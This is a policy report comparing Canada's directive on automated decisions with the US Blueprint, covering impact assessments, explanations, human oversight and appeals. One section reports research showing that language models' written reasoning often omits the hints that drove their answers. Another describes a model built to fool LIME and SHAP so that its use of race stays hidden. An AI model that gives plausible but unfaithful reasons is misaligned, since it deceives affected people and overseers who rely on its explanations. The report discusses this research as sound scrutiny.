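In the Blueprint, the assessment belongs mainly to the principle on algorithmic discrimination. The technical companion describes a report that covers at least:

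- the results of any consultation
- equity assessments from the design stage, which examine how the system could affect disadvantaged groups
- accessibility design and testing
- disparity testing, and any disparities that remain
- the steps taken to reduce those disparities, and how well they worked

The report should state who carried out the assessment, who evaluated the system and how the problems they found will be corrected. It should be in plain language and machine-readable, and public "whenever possible". The White House office also wanted independent evaluators, such as researchers, journalists and auditors, to have access to systems to test them.

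The Blueprint has no questionnaire, standard template, score or threshold. A company therefore can't use a low score to justify skipping a safeguard, but it also can't tell from the document whether it has done enough. Two firms with similar hiring filters could publish reports that differ in length, method and candour, and both could reasonably say that they had followed the Blueprint.

The Blueprint handles test results better than the Directive. A Canadian official can earn mitigation points for having a process to test for bias, whatever the tests find, although officials do report differences in performance between groups on the new questionnaire. The American report would include the findings and what the developer did about them, which a rejected job applicant could use more than a statement that a process exists.

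The Blueprint also explicitly allows for not deploying a system, or withdrawing it, if testing goes badly. On the Canadian form, officials state whether they considered alternatives without automation, but no score rules out building the system. Even at Level IV, the result is more safeguards and a decision by the Treasury Board.

### Who fills it in, and does it change anything?

The person who answers the Canadian assessment questions usually works for the organisation that wants the system. For the employment insurance model, the named respondent was a senior economic analyst in the branch that delivers the benefits, and the project was meant to reduce that branch's backlog. The immigration assessment lists its respondent as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC". People inside a programme know it best, which is a good reason for them to do the assessment, but they also have an interest in the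 outcome.

Some of the employment insurance answers look like form-filling. Officials used the same paragraph to justify their ratings for rights and freedoms, for equality and dignity, and for how long the effects would last. It explains how the model will reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload, but doesn't mention claimants' rights. The department also recorded that it had consulted nobody outside the federal government and had not done a GBA Plus of the data. It only had to disclose this, and the answers lost it a few mitigation points without changing its impact level.

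According to the previous online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the questionnaire took at least 35 minutes. Answers stayed on the user's own computer, and users could repeat the questionnaire as often as they liked. This helps a team see how a different design would score. It could equally help a team find out which answers produce Level II, though the published assessments contain no evidence that anyone has used it for that purpose.

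The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studied the Canadian tool, warned that scores can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread them, especially if there is little guidance on how to use the tool. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which spent 18 months piloting assessments, concluded that they reflect the institutions that run them and can be superficial unless they rest on real relationships with the people affected. In its assessment toolkit, Data & Society (2026) recommended involving communities before deployment, ideally from when an agency first asks vendors for information, whereas a Canadian department can complete its questionnaire without speaking to any clients.

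In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, proposed an assessment that gave outsiders a much larger role. Its framework was meant to help affected communities examine the claims made about systems and determine "where – or if – their use is acceptable." Canada kept the name but made the department responsible for the assessment. The home-care audit by legal advocates and care providers was closer to the original idea, and it led to changes in the algorithm.

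It is unclear whether the Canadian assessment changes how systems are designed. Lehagre (2021), in *L'évaluation d'impact algorithmique*, a study for the French government's digital department, described algorithmic impact assessment in general as a tool not yet proven. The full report, published by Etalab (2021), which commissioned it, examined the Canadian questionnaire along with others from Europe and the United States. Five years later the evidence is still thin, partly because Canada publishes the assessment from just before launch and any later updates, but not the one from the design stage. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two to see whether a team changed anything because of its first score.

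The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's team called the tool a work in progress in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), and had already changed its questions and scoring several times. During the third review of the directive in 2022, people the Secretariat consulted wanted it to make assessments better and easier to find. In reply, the Secretariat listed two issues for future reviews, the scoring and the adequacy of safeguards for low-impact projects, which are the clearest weaknesses in the employment insurance case.

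Later changes dealt mostly with the quality of the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote a guide to make them more consistent, and the Government of Canada described the 2025 update as adding more detailed questions and more space to explain impacts and mitigations. Someone who says that a system has no biased training data must now explain how they checked, and someone who didn't consult the clients most affected must say why. This makes poorly supported answers easier for readers to spot, though at Level I there may still be no readers outside the department.

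Other critics would drop the questionnaire approach for the riskiest systems. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission to the fourth review from AIGS Canada, a group concerned with advanced AI, recommended mandatory safety cases and continuous monitoring, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The department would have to make that argument and someone else would have to accept it, which is much more demanding than choosing from a list of answers. A safety case would be excessive for a tool that sorts work permit applications by written rules, but reasonable for a system whose errors could lead to someone being wrongly removed from the country.

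## What must people be told about an automated decision?

Being open about an automated decision involves public documentation as well as notice and explanation. Public documentation is a general account of how the system works that anyone can read. An organisation can provide any one of the three without the others.

The technical companion to the Blueprint describes two cases where people got none of these. In one, a child welfare agency formally investigated a parent because of an algorithm's assessment of maltreatment risk, and the parent never learned that the agency was collecting data for the assessment. In the other, people whom a policing system rated most likely to commit or suffer gun violence were put on a watch list, with no public explanation of how the system chose them. Notice alone would have helped the parent, who could then have asked what data the agency held. It would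 have helped the people on the watch list much less, because they also needed to know which of their arrests or social ties had counted against them.

### Notice

The April 2023 text of the directive requires notice from Level II upward. Before the decision, the department must tell people that an automated system will make it in whole or in part. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires this in every channel that the service uses, so people who apply by telephone should be told as well as those who apply online. The notice must be prominent and in plain language, but it can be general. One sentence on an application page would probably be enough, and it need not name the software or the company that built it.

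The Blueprint has no levels, so its notice principle applies to every system within its scope, apart from the exceptions for police and security work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also expected notices to contain more, including who designed each component of the system and who is using it. People should get an update when the system's use or key functions change significantly. The office suggested testing whether users can find notices, read them quickly and act on them. Naming the designer is useful when the organisation using a tool doesn't understand it. A landlord may not know why a screening product gave a tenant a low score, but the company that sells it might.

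During the fourth review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed requiring notice at Level I too, to strengthen transparency and accountability for all automated decision systems. It also proposed slightly rewording the notice requirement to cover any decision that a system makes or assists, which is clearer for a tool that only gives an officer a score.

These were proposals from November 2024. The Government of Canada said the amendments of 24 June 2025 increased the transparency of systems and their impacts, but it did not mention Level I, so we cannot assume that every Canadian system now comes with notice.

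### Public documentation

A Canadian department must publish the impact assessment for every system in scope. At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text also requires it to publish a plain-language account of how the system's components work and how the system supports the decision, the results of any reviews or audits, and a description of the training data. If the training data is already public in anonymised form, a link to it is enough.

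The Secretariat proposed replacing this account with a single published explanation for every level. This would be an improvement for Level I and II systems, because the results of their reviews and audits would become public as well. However, the proposed list covers the data a system uses when it runs but not the data used to train it. Outsiders looking for bias in a machine learning model would therefore lose one of the more useful pieces of information they had.

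By late November 2025 the government had also published an early version of an AI register, which collects information about federal systems in one place. Officials compiled it from existing sources, including published impact assessments and answers to questions in Parliament, so for now it mainly makes this information easier to find.

Under the Blueprint, documentation should be public, easy to find and in plain language, and it should describe the whole system, including the parts that people carry out. A description of a benefits algorithm is not much use if readers can't tell whether a caseworker checks the result. The Blueprint also calls for organisations to publish assessments of how clear their notices and explanations are, and the directive's 2023 text has no equivalent.

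### What a Canadian explanation contains

A published general explanation is enough at Level I, but from Level II the client also gets an individual one with any denial of a benefit or service, or any regulatory action, such as a penalty. The April 2023 text lists what each must contain:

| Element | General explanation, Level I | Individual explanation, Levels II to IV |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What the system does in the decision process | The same |
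| Data | Input data, its source and how the department collected it | Training data and the client's own data, with sources and collection methods, as applicable |
| Method | Criteria for evaluating the data and the operations applied to it | The same, for the client's data |
| Output | What the system produced and how to interpret it | The same |
| Reasons | Principal factors behind a decision | A justification of the decision, including the principal factors |
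| Recourse | Options for challenging the decision, where appropriate | The same |

At Levels II to IV, the department must also publish a general description of these elements. All of this is in addition to any reasons the law already requires.

An individual explanation is required only when the result is bad, which sensibly saves effort but leaves some gaps. Someone whose application spends eight months in a slow queue because software judged it complex has not been denied a benefit, so no explanation is required. Someone who gets half the amount they applied for may or may not have been denied a benefit, depending on how the department interprets "denied".

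Before April 2023, the directive already required departments to provide a "meaningful explanation" but didn't define it. In their staff report for the third review, Bitar and colleagues treated this as a serious gap and recommended setting criteria, most of which became the list above. They also drew on a distinction in the government's *Guideline on Service and Digital*. Explainability concerns techniques that approximate how a model produces its output, while interpretability is about how far people can communicate and understand that process. For example, a list of 200 variables with a decimal weight for each would make a model explainable in this sense but wouldn't help a claimant understand the decision.

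The fourth review aimed to reduce length and repetition. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed moving the general information to a web page that the letter would link to. The letter would give the reason for the decision and describe how the system reached its output, including the principal factors and details such as a decision tree or the weights of certain factors. It would also state how officers used the output, which the 2023 list does not include.

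This would probably make for a better letter. But the proposed list of its contents no longer includes the client's own data, which appears only as a general category on the web page. Many wrong refusals result from a wrong fact, and the client is best placed to spot it. A department could still include the data among the principal factors, but it would have more discretion to leave it out.

### The Blueprint's tests for an explanation

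The Blueprint's technical companion sets out qualities that an explanation should have. The Blueprint does not list what an explanation should contain, so organisations have to work that out themselves.

The explanation should state its purpose and fit both that purpose and its audience. Someone who just wants to know what happened needs less than someone preparing an appeal, and the version for a claimant may differ from the one for her lawyer or for the caseworker who uses the system. The office took a broad view of what counts as an explanation. An online calculator that lets people try different incomes and see the result could qualify, because an explanation doesn't have to be a sentence about causes.

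The amount of explanation should also rise with the risk. Finally, an explanation should be valid, meaning that it accurately reflects the factors that led to the decision. The office allowed organisations to simplify explanations, for example to avoid helping fraudsters, but only in a scientifically supportable way and with error ranges where appropriate.

Validity is the most valuable of these tests, and the Canadian list has no close equivalent. A department could address every item on the 2023 list with statements that are clear and relevant but wrong about what the model did. The department's general duties to test and monitor the system might expose the error, but the explanation rule doesn't mention accuracy.

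The Blueprint also covers more outcomes than the directive. Under it, people should know how and why a system determined any outcome that affects them, good or bad, even when the system was only one input among several.

### Transparent models and after-the-fact explanations

The Blueprint sets its strictest transparency standard for settings where a risk assessment finds that the consequences are high, or where people expect extensive oversight, as in criminal justice and some public sector work. There it calls for organisations to use only fully transparent models, so that the system's full behaviour can be explained in advance rather than interpreted after a decision.

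A points table is a transparent model because you can read the points for each answer, add them up by hand and get the same total as the computer. You can also follow a short decision tree by hand. A large neural network is not transparent, since its output depends on millions of numbers that mean nothing individually.

For models like that, developers usually generate an explanation afterwards. One common technique, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, such as one with a higher income and another with a different age. It runs all of them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula become the list of factors given to the applicant. The formula only approximates how the model behaves near that one file.

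Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against relying on explanations of opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader can't tell where. Rudin also disputed the belief that opaque models are more accurate. A few rules based on age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

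Developers can also deliberately build a model so that after-the-fact explanations hide how it makes decisions. Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a model that could tell real files from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP, a similar technique, generate. The model used race to decide real cases and a harmless variable to decide the artificial ones, and the explanations mostly pointed to the harmless variable. Even an honest department could buy software from a company that did this.

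There are reasonable objections to the Blueprint's rule. Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for structured data, such as tables of incomes and ages, and much weaker for images and free text. If a disability claim depends on a doctor's letter, a short set of rules can't process it. A model with 4,000 rules is transparent in principle, but too long for people to read in practice. Taken literally, the rule would also keep every large language model out of high-stakes decisions. That may be right for sentencing, but it would be harmful where such a model catches errors that tired officials miss. The office left it to a risk assessment to determine which settings count as high-stakes, so an organisation that disliked the rule could try to use the assessment to avoid it.

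Canada does not restrict the type of model at any impact level. In its spring 2025 questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks officials whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is difficult to interpret or explain, and why they chose the model. But even the worst answers in the section on the algorithm raise the risk score by less than nine percentage points. Bitar and colleagues noted that the government's guideline recommends considering explainability when choosing a model and mentions neural networks as a likely difficulty. A department can follow this advice and still choose a neural network.

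In theory, Canada's explanation duty indirectly limits which systems a department can use, since a department that can't identify the principal factors in a decision can't comply. In practice, the department can run an explanation technique such as LIME and list whatever factors it produces, so whether the Canadian approach is adequate depends largely on how much you trust those techniques. For benefits and permits, where most of the data is structured and a points table would often be enough, the Blueprint's rule seems better.

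### A refusal letter

Suppose a Level II system decides applications for the hardship grant from the previous section without an officer. It uses a points table that officials devised, with up to 50 points for low income, 20 for dependants and 30 for high rent. An applicant needs 55.

One applicant, a mother of two who lost her job in March, gets 18 points for income, 16 for dependants and 12 for rent. Her total is 46, so the system refuses her. The income figure came from last year's tax return, when she was still working. With her current income, she would have scored 35 points for income and 63 in total.

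| Item | Letter under the directive (April 2023 text) | Letter under the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | It scored the application and refused it without an officer | The same |
| Data | Income from last year's tax return; dependants and rent from her form | No separate duty, but a valid explanation would have to mention the income figure |
| Method | Points for each factor and the pass mark of 55 | Mostly in the public documentation |
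| Output | 46 out of 100, and what that means | How and why the system reached a refusal |
| Main reasons | Low points for income and rent | The same, with any simplification scientifically supportable |
| Who is responsible | Not on the list | The department and whoever designed the system, named in the notice |
| Challenging it | The options open to her, where appropriate | Enough detail for an appeal, if that is the explanation's purpose |
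| Form | Plain language | Plain language, in a language and at a reading level that suit her |
| If she had been approved | No individual explanation | An explanation of the approval |

The line stating what data was used helps the applicant most, because once she sees that the department used last year's income, she knows what went wrong and what evidence to send. The directive's 2023 text requires that line, but under the Blueprint it appears only if someone decides that a useful explanation needs it. A less careful organisation might write only that her income was too high, which accurately describes the calculation but would probably leave her thinking the refusal was correct.

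Neither document expressly requires the department to tell her what she would most like to know, which is how low her income would have had to be to change the result. That figure is easy to work out from the points table. With a neural network, the department would have to rerun her file with different incomes to find it, and there might not be a single figure.

The Canadian letter has another advantage, which is that the department has to send it. An American state running the same programme could ignore the Blueprint, though other law might require some reasons. (For credit refusals, federal law already does.)

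### Source code and trade secrets

The organisation that made the decision also gives the explanation, so someone else may need to examine the system to check the explanation. Both documents provide for this, in different ways.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text requires departments to release custom source code that the government owns. They can withhold code that processes data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C (the most sensitive grade of information outside national security), as well as anything that would be exempt under the Access to Information Act. Most benefit files probably fall below Protected C, so the code for the hardship grant should be public. A programmer could then check that the system gives 35 points for the applicant's current income.

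The rule never applied to software that a company owns. For such software, the department must obtain and keep a copy of every released version, and the government must retain the right to access and test the system. It can use this right when a specific audit, investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case requires it, and it can bring in outside reviewers. A department that signs a standard commercial licence without these terms breaches the directive. In guidance from October 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to raise trade secrets and licensing limits with their lawyers.

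The fourth review proposed dropping the requirement to release source code. The Secretariat reasoned that automated decision systems had become an exception, since the government had rescinded the older requirement to release its other source code. But an exception seems justified, because software that decides who gets a benefit is different from software that books meeting rooms. The proposal would have kept the right to test company software and extended the duty to keep copies so that it covered all software, including the government's own.

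The October 2025 guidance gives 6.2.6 as the clause on access to proprietary systems. In the 2023 text, clause 6.2.6 covered the release of source code. The new number matches the proposal, which suggests that the clauses were renumbered as planned, but it doesn't show whether the duty to release source code survived under another number.

To help people challenge automated decisions in sensitive domains such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, the White House office wanted companies to consider limited waivers of confidentiality, including for trade secrets, where meaningful oversight requires them. The waivers would cover access to source code, documentation and data during a lawsuit, under a court order or another arrangement that keeps the material from spreading.

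*Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose the formula it had used, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered the state to hand it over, the plaintiffs' experts found serious flaws, including that the state had discarded most of its historical records before building the formula. The court held that the formula was unconstitutional. A letter listing the principal factors in each decision would not have revealed these flaws.

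The Canadian right to test belongs to the government, not the client, so it would help in a case like that only if the government chose to use it or a court pushed the government to. The Blueprint would give the client's lawyer a direct route, but it only recommends that companies consider providing one.

### Do explanations help?

Researchers can more easily show that explanations make people feel better informed than that they help people overturn wrong decisions. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people descriptions of loan decisions that varied in whether they included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations improved people's sense that they had received fair information, while being able to contest the decision improved their sense that the process was fair. So people would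 probably be more satisfied with a well-explained decision if they could also appeal it. However, the participants judged imaginary loans, and none had to write an appeal.

The type of explanation also affects which problems people notice. Dodge and colleagues, in *Explaining Models* (2019), showed more than 160 online workers different explanations of a model that predicted reoffending. Some styles were better at exposing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others at exposing unfair differences between particular cases. This supports Canada's combination of a published general explanation and an individual one. It also counts against requiring only the general explanation for Level I decisions, because an individual error is hard to spot from a web page.

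Language models raise a newer problem because they can write a fluent reason for any decision. A department might use one to summarise a file, recommend a refusal and draft the letter. The letter would look better than most that officials write, but the reasons in it might not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to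 be longer, so length and detail are not evidence that an explanation is honest.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation, and counted how often a model gave contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. GPT-4o-mini did this in about 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, in 0.04%. The low figure is encouraging, but the test only catches models that contradict themselves, so a model that consistently favoured applicants from one city and always gave a plausible reason would pass.

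Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are probably out of date. The problem for explanation rules doesn't depend on the exact rate, because a claimant has only one letter and can't see how the model would have treated a slightly different file. One of the mitigation questions on the Canadian questionnaire is whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. The answer for a language model is almost automatically "yes", whether or not the reasons are true, so it is less informative than the same answer for a points table.

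A department can check whether a letter gives the real reason for a decision by rerunning the file with one fact changed. If the letter gives income as the reason, changing the income by enough should change the recommendation, and changing the applicant's name or postal code should not. Neither document describes this test, but an organisation that used a language model would struggle to meet the Blueprint's validity standard without a similar one. To run the test months later for an appeal, the department would need the exact version of the system that made the decision. Officials must state on the Canadian questionnaire whether their audit trail records that version.

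## When must a human decide, and how can a decision be challenged?

An accurate refusal letter would show the mother in the hardship-grant example that the department had used the wrong year's income, but to get the grant she would still need someone with the power to change the result. A human can enter an automated decision at four different points, though people often use "human in the loop" for all of them.

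| Arrangement | When the human comes in | Who sets it off | Blueprint | Directive (April 2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out to a human | Before the system handles the case | The affected person | Yes, "where appropriate" | No |
| Human final decision | In every case, before the result takes effect | Nobody needs to | Human consideration before high-risk decisions | Levels III and IV |
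| Human override | When an official notices a problem | The official | Part of fallback and escalation | Intervention points at Levels III and IV |
| Human review on appeal | After the decision | The affected person | Yes | Only where another rule already provides it |

Each arrangement has a different weakness. An opt-out is useless to someone who doesn't know that a system is involved, and an official who makes every final decision may just agree with the system. The power to override a system only helps if someone has the time and courage to use it. In one of the Blueprint's cases, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, so she couldn't get pain medication. Even after she tracked down the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the system. An appeal only helps people who learn about the decision in time to challenge it.

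### Opting out "where appropriate"

The Blueprint's technical companion says that people should get brief, clear instructions for opting out, and that neither the request nor the human process that follows should be slow or unreasonably burdensome.

The need for a human is clearest when an automated system shuts people out completely. The Blueprint describes an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to have a smartphone to verify their identity, with no human option readily available. Applicants without a smartphone could not use the system, however strong their claim.

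It is much less clear when else an opt-out is appropriate. The office says this depends on what people can reasonably expect in a given context, with a focus on broad accessibility and on protecting the public from especially harmful impacts. It didn't list the decisions that qualify or say who decides, so in practice the choice falls to the organisation that runs the system and would have to pay for the alternative. Reasonable expectations also change, so the standard could weaken without anyone amending the text. For example, if people stopped expecting a person to read job applications, an employer could argue that a human alternative was no longer appropriate.

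The office probably needed some such qualifier. Without one, people committing fraud would opt out of fraud checks, for example. A human alternative can also be worse than the system, for instance if the official is more prejudiced than the software or takes three months to do what the software does in a day. To address this, the office asked organisations to compare how fair the outcomes of the two routes are and to publish statistics on who chooses the human one. Those figures could help identify a second-class service, for instance if mostly older applicants opted out and they waited twice as long.

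### Fallback and waiting times

People who stay with the automated system should still be able to reach a person when it fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest. The Blueprint calls this fallback and escalation: fallback gives people another way to complete the task, and escalation passes the case to someone with authority to decide it.

Signature checks on postal ballots are a good example of fallback. Election offices in many parts of the United States use software to compare the signature on a ballot with the one on file, and it works less well for voters who have disabilities or have changed their name. At least 24 states had laws that let voters correct a mismatch so that their vote would count.

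The office set two conditions beyond having a complaints line. First, where a system can cause immediate harm, such as withholding wages, a human should be available at once, and before the harm if possible. Second, when a challenge succeeds, staff should enter the new decision in every part of the system, undo the consequences of the old one, such as a debt on the claimant's credit record, and take steps to prevent the same error.

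Organisations should also publish the number and kinds of requests for human consideration they receive, and the average and longest waits for a reply. The longest wait matters because the average can be three days even if someone waited four months for a reply about their rent.

In sensitive domains such as criminal justice and health, the Blueprint also says that automated systems should not directly intervene in high-risk situations, such as sentencing or medical care, without human consideration. Consideration is a weaker requirement than a human decision, since a judge who glances at a risk score before passing the sentence it suggests has arguably considered the case.

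### The Canadian rules

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's April 2023 text of the directive lets Level I and II systems decide without a human, and requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. A system's level depends on its impact assessment score, so the requirement may apply to few systems. *Q-1772* (2023), a reply from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) to a member of Parliament, lists the seven impact assessments the department had published by then. All seven were rated Level II, so the directive didn't require a human to make the final decision for any of the tools, including those for refugee sponsorship and spousal immigration.

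The directive has no opt-out at any impact level, and the Secretariat didn't propose one in its fourth review. An opt-out would require departments to keep enough staff to process applications by hand, which would remove part of the reason for automating. But the case for an opt-out is arguably stronger in government than in the private sector, because federal clients can't go elsewhere, as bank customers sometimes can.

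The directive requires departments to provide clients with any applicable options for challenging a decision. It creates no new options, so what people get depends on the programme. Someone who disagrees with an employment insurance decision can ask for a reconsideration within 30 days and then appeal to a tribunal. Someone abroad who is refused a visitor visa cannot appeal to a tribunal, but can apply again or ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge the refusal, generally within 60 days. The court looks at whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. If not, it usually sends the application back to another officer, probably too late for an applicant who wanted to attend an event such as a wedding.

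In November 2024, the Secretariat proposed changes to all of this. The main ones were:

- At Levels I and II, humans would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system.
- At Levels III and IV, humans would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, as well as making the final decision.
- Departments would document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems.
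- Recourse options would have to be timely, effective and easy to access.

The first would close an odd gap, since the 2023 text doesn't expressly say that anyone can overrule a Level II system. The last would be the biggest change, because it would make departments responsible for whether challenges work in practice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the directive gained a duty to document overrides and complaints in June 2025. The Government of Canada said the amendments enhanced testing and monitoring. In the Secretariat's October 2025 guidance, two later clauses in the quality assurance section are also numbered two places higher than in the 2023 text, which fits new duties having been added earlier in that section. The recourse duty may not have changed, since the same guidance describes it as "providing applicable recourse options to challenge the decisions", which is close to the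 old wording and doesn't mention timeliness. Neither source establishes what the amended clauses require.

### How Canada sorts visa applications

Canada's visitor visa system shows how these arrangements work together. An officer has to decide whether each applicant is eligible and admissible. Eligibility means meeting the conditions of the visa, such as having enough money and being likely to leave at the end of the stay. Admissibility covers security and criminal checks.

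IRCC began using the system in 2018 for applications from China and India, because there were so many, and IRCC (2022) announced its extension to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. As IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes it, an application goes through these steps:

1. The system sorts it by complexity, using rules that officers wrote and others that came from analysing data.
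2. If the application is routine, the system approves its eligibility. Some people whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years fall into this group.
3. An officer then checks the applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the system's finding on eligibility, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.
4. If the system doesn't approve eligibility, an officer assesses the whole application. The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

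To check that the system works properly, IRCC also has humans fully review a percentage of the applications the system would have approved. It said that officers can assess the eligibility of non-complex files 87% faster with the system, but this measures the time spent on one step, not how long applicants wait.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the system's published impact assessment and its peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as little to none, mainly because it only makes positive determinations. According to the assessment, officers don't see the rules behind the sorting or the system's analysis of a file. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree and praised its transparency, but suggested trying more complex models.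 IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The peer review dates from 2018, a year before the directive, and the Government of Canada notes in its record of the assessment that the review doesn't cover everything in the directive.

The directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision in a Level II system, so IRCC went further than it had to. But IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software gives some applications final approval without an officer: emergency travel for Ukrainians and the electronic travel authorisation, a short online clearance for visitors who don't need a visa. It is reasonable to leave officers out of approvals, since an applicant is unlikely to complain about being approved. Mistakes instead affect border security or the people whose applications the software leaves in the slower queue.

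### What applicants and lawyers object to

Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Only about 160 of them (5%) were specifically about visitor visas, and people who post about their visas on Reddit are probably more frustrated than most applicants. The complaints are still informative, and they fall into three groups.

Some applicants couldn't understand their refusals. One person described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. He declared C$1,500, and the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. Others debated how much money would have been enough and advised each other to send property deeds or letters from employers.

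This complaint is about the officers, since only they can refuse an application. Immigration lawyers have made a similar complaint about Chinook, a separate tool that condenses visa files for officers. They say that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information and sent generic refusals that didn't address the evidence. IRCC replies that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and uses no AI. Both sides could be right, because a spreadsheet can affect a decision by leaving out a document that would have changed the officer's mind. The Government of Canada itself says the directive covers systems that summarise client information to help officers determine eligibility.

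The second complaint is that nationality, travel history or the choice of visa office affects how IRCC treats an application. The impact assessment mentions testing for gender bias but, according to Das and colleagues, doesn't cover nationality or financial means in any depth. Nationality clearly mattered in one respect, because for about four years the system handled only applications from China and India. A rule that favours people with previous visas probably also favours nationalities that officers approved more often in the past. None of this shows that the system treats anyone unfairly, but applicants have good reason to ask whether it does, and a test by nationality would answer them better than a general assurance.

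The third complaint is about delay. One person had a time-sensitive job offer, and another was pregnant and wanted her parents to come to support her. Das and colleagues argue that the system mostly speeds up cases that were already easy, while complicated ones continue to wait. IRCC argues that officers have more time for complex cases when software handles the routine ones. Waiting times for easy and complicated cases before and after 2022 would show who is right. None of the four arrangements helps much with delay, because a person stuck in a queue has no decision to appeal, although if the delay is unreasonable, the Federal Court can order the department to make a decision.

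In reply to the study, IRCC told New Canadian Media, for its article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that it trains officers to assess applications fairly whatever the applicant's country of origin. It also said that its tools are mainly rules-based, work under human oversight, and "do not make or alter decisions." The last claim is hard to reconcile with the department's web page, where IRCC lists the visitor visa tool under "Automated decision making" and says that it automatically approves eligibility. IRCC presumably means final decisions, but a finding on eligibility is also a decision, which is why the directive covers it.

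### Michigan's fraud system

The Blueprint also describes a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with small discrepancies in their files. The state withheld their wages and seized their tax refunds, and they had no chance to explain themselves to a person. The Blueprint doesn't name the system, but the description matches the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency began using in October 2013.

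MiDAS compared what claimants reported with employers' records. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the software could spread it evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have been earning while claiming benefits. The software then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they hadn't used for months. If they didn't reply within about ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repaying the money, so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt before interest.

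The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made by itself and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings from the same period that involved staff, and about 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure what the staff contributed. Still, with an error rate that high, staff involvement was a weak safeguard.

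Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people the agency had wronged could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, about seven years after the fully automated findings stopped.

Claimants had a right to appeal, and the notices mentioned it, so the agency could have argued that it was meeting a recourse duty like the one in Canada's 2023 text. But appeals didn't help many claimants, because they saw the notice only after the deadline, when the state had already started taking their money. The Canadian proposal for timely, effective and accessible recourse would have covered this failure, and so would the Blueprint's call for a human to be available before a system withholds anyone's wages. At Level II, the 2023 directive would have required the agency to explain any penalty, but the software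 could still have made the finding alone.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make things worse, because having a human in the process makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the official who makes the final decision. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it.

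Experiments on automation bias mostly support his first point. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it missed six events that the students could have seen on their instruments. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. When the aid's instructions contradicted the other instruments, students followed them about 65% of the time.

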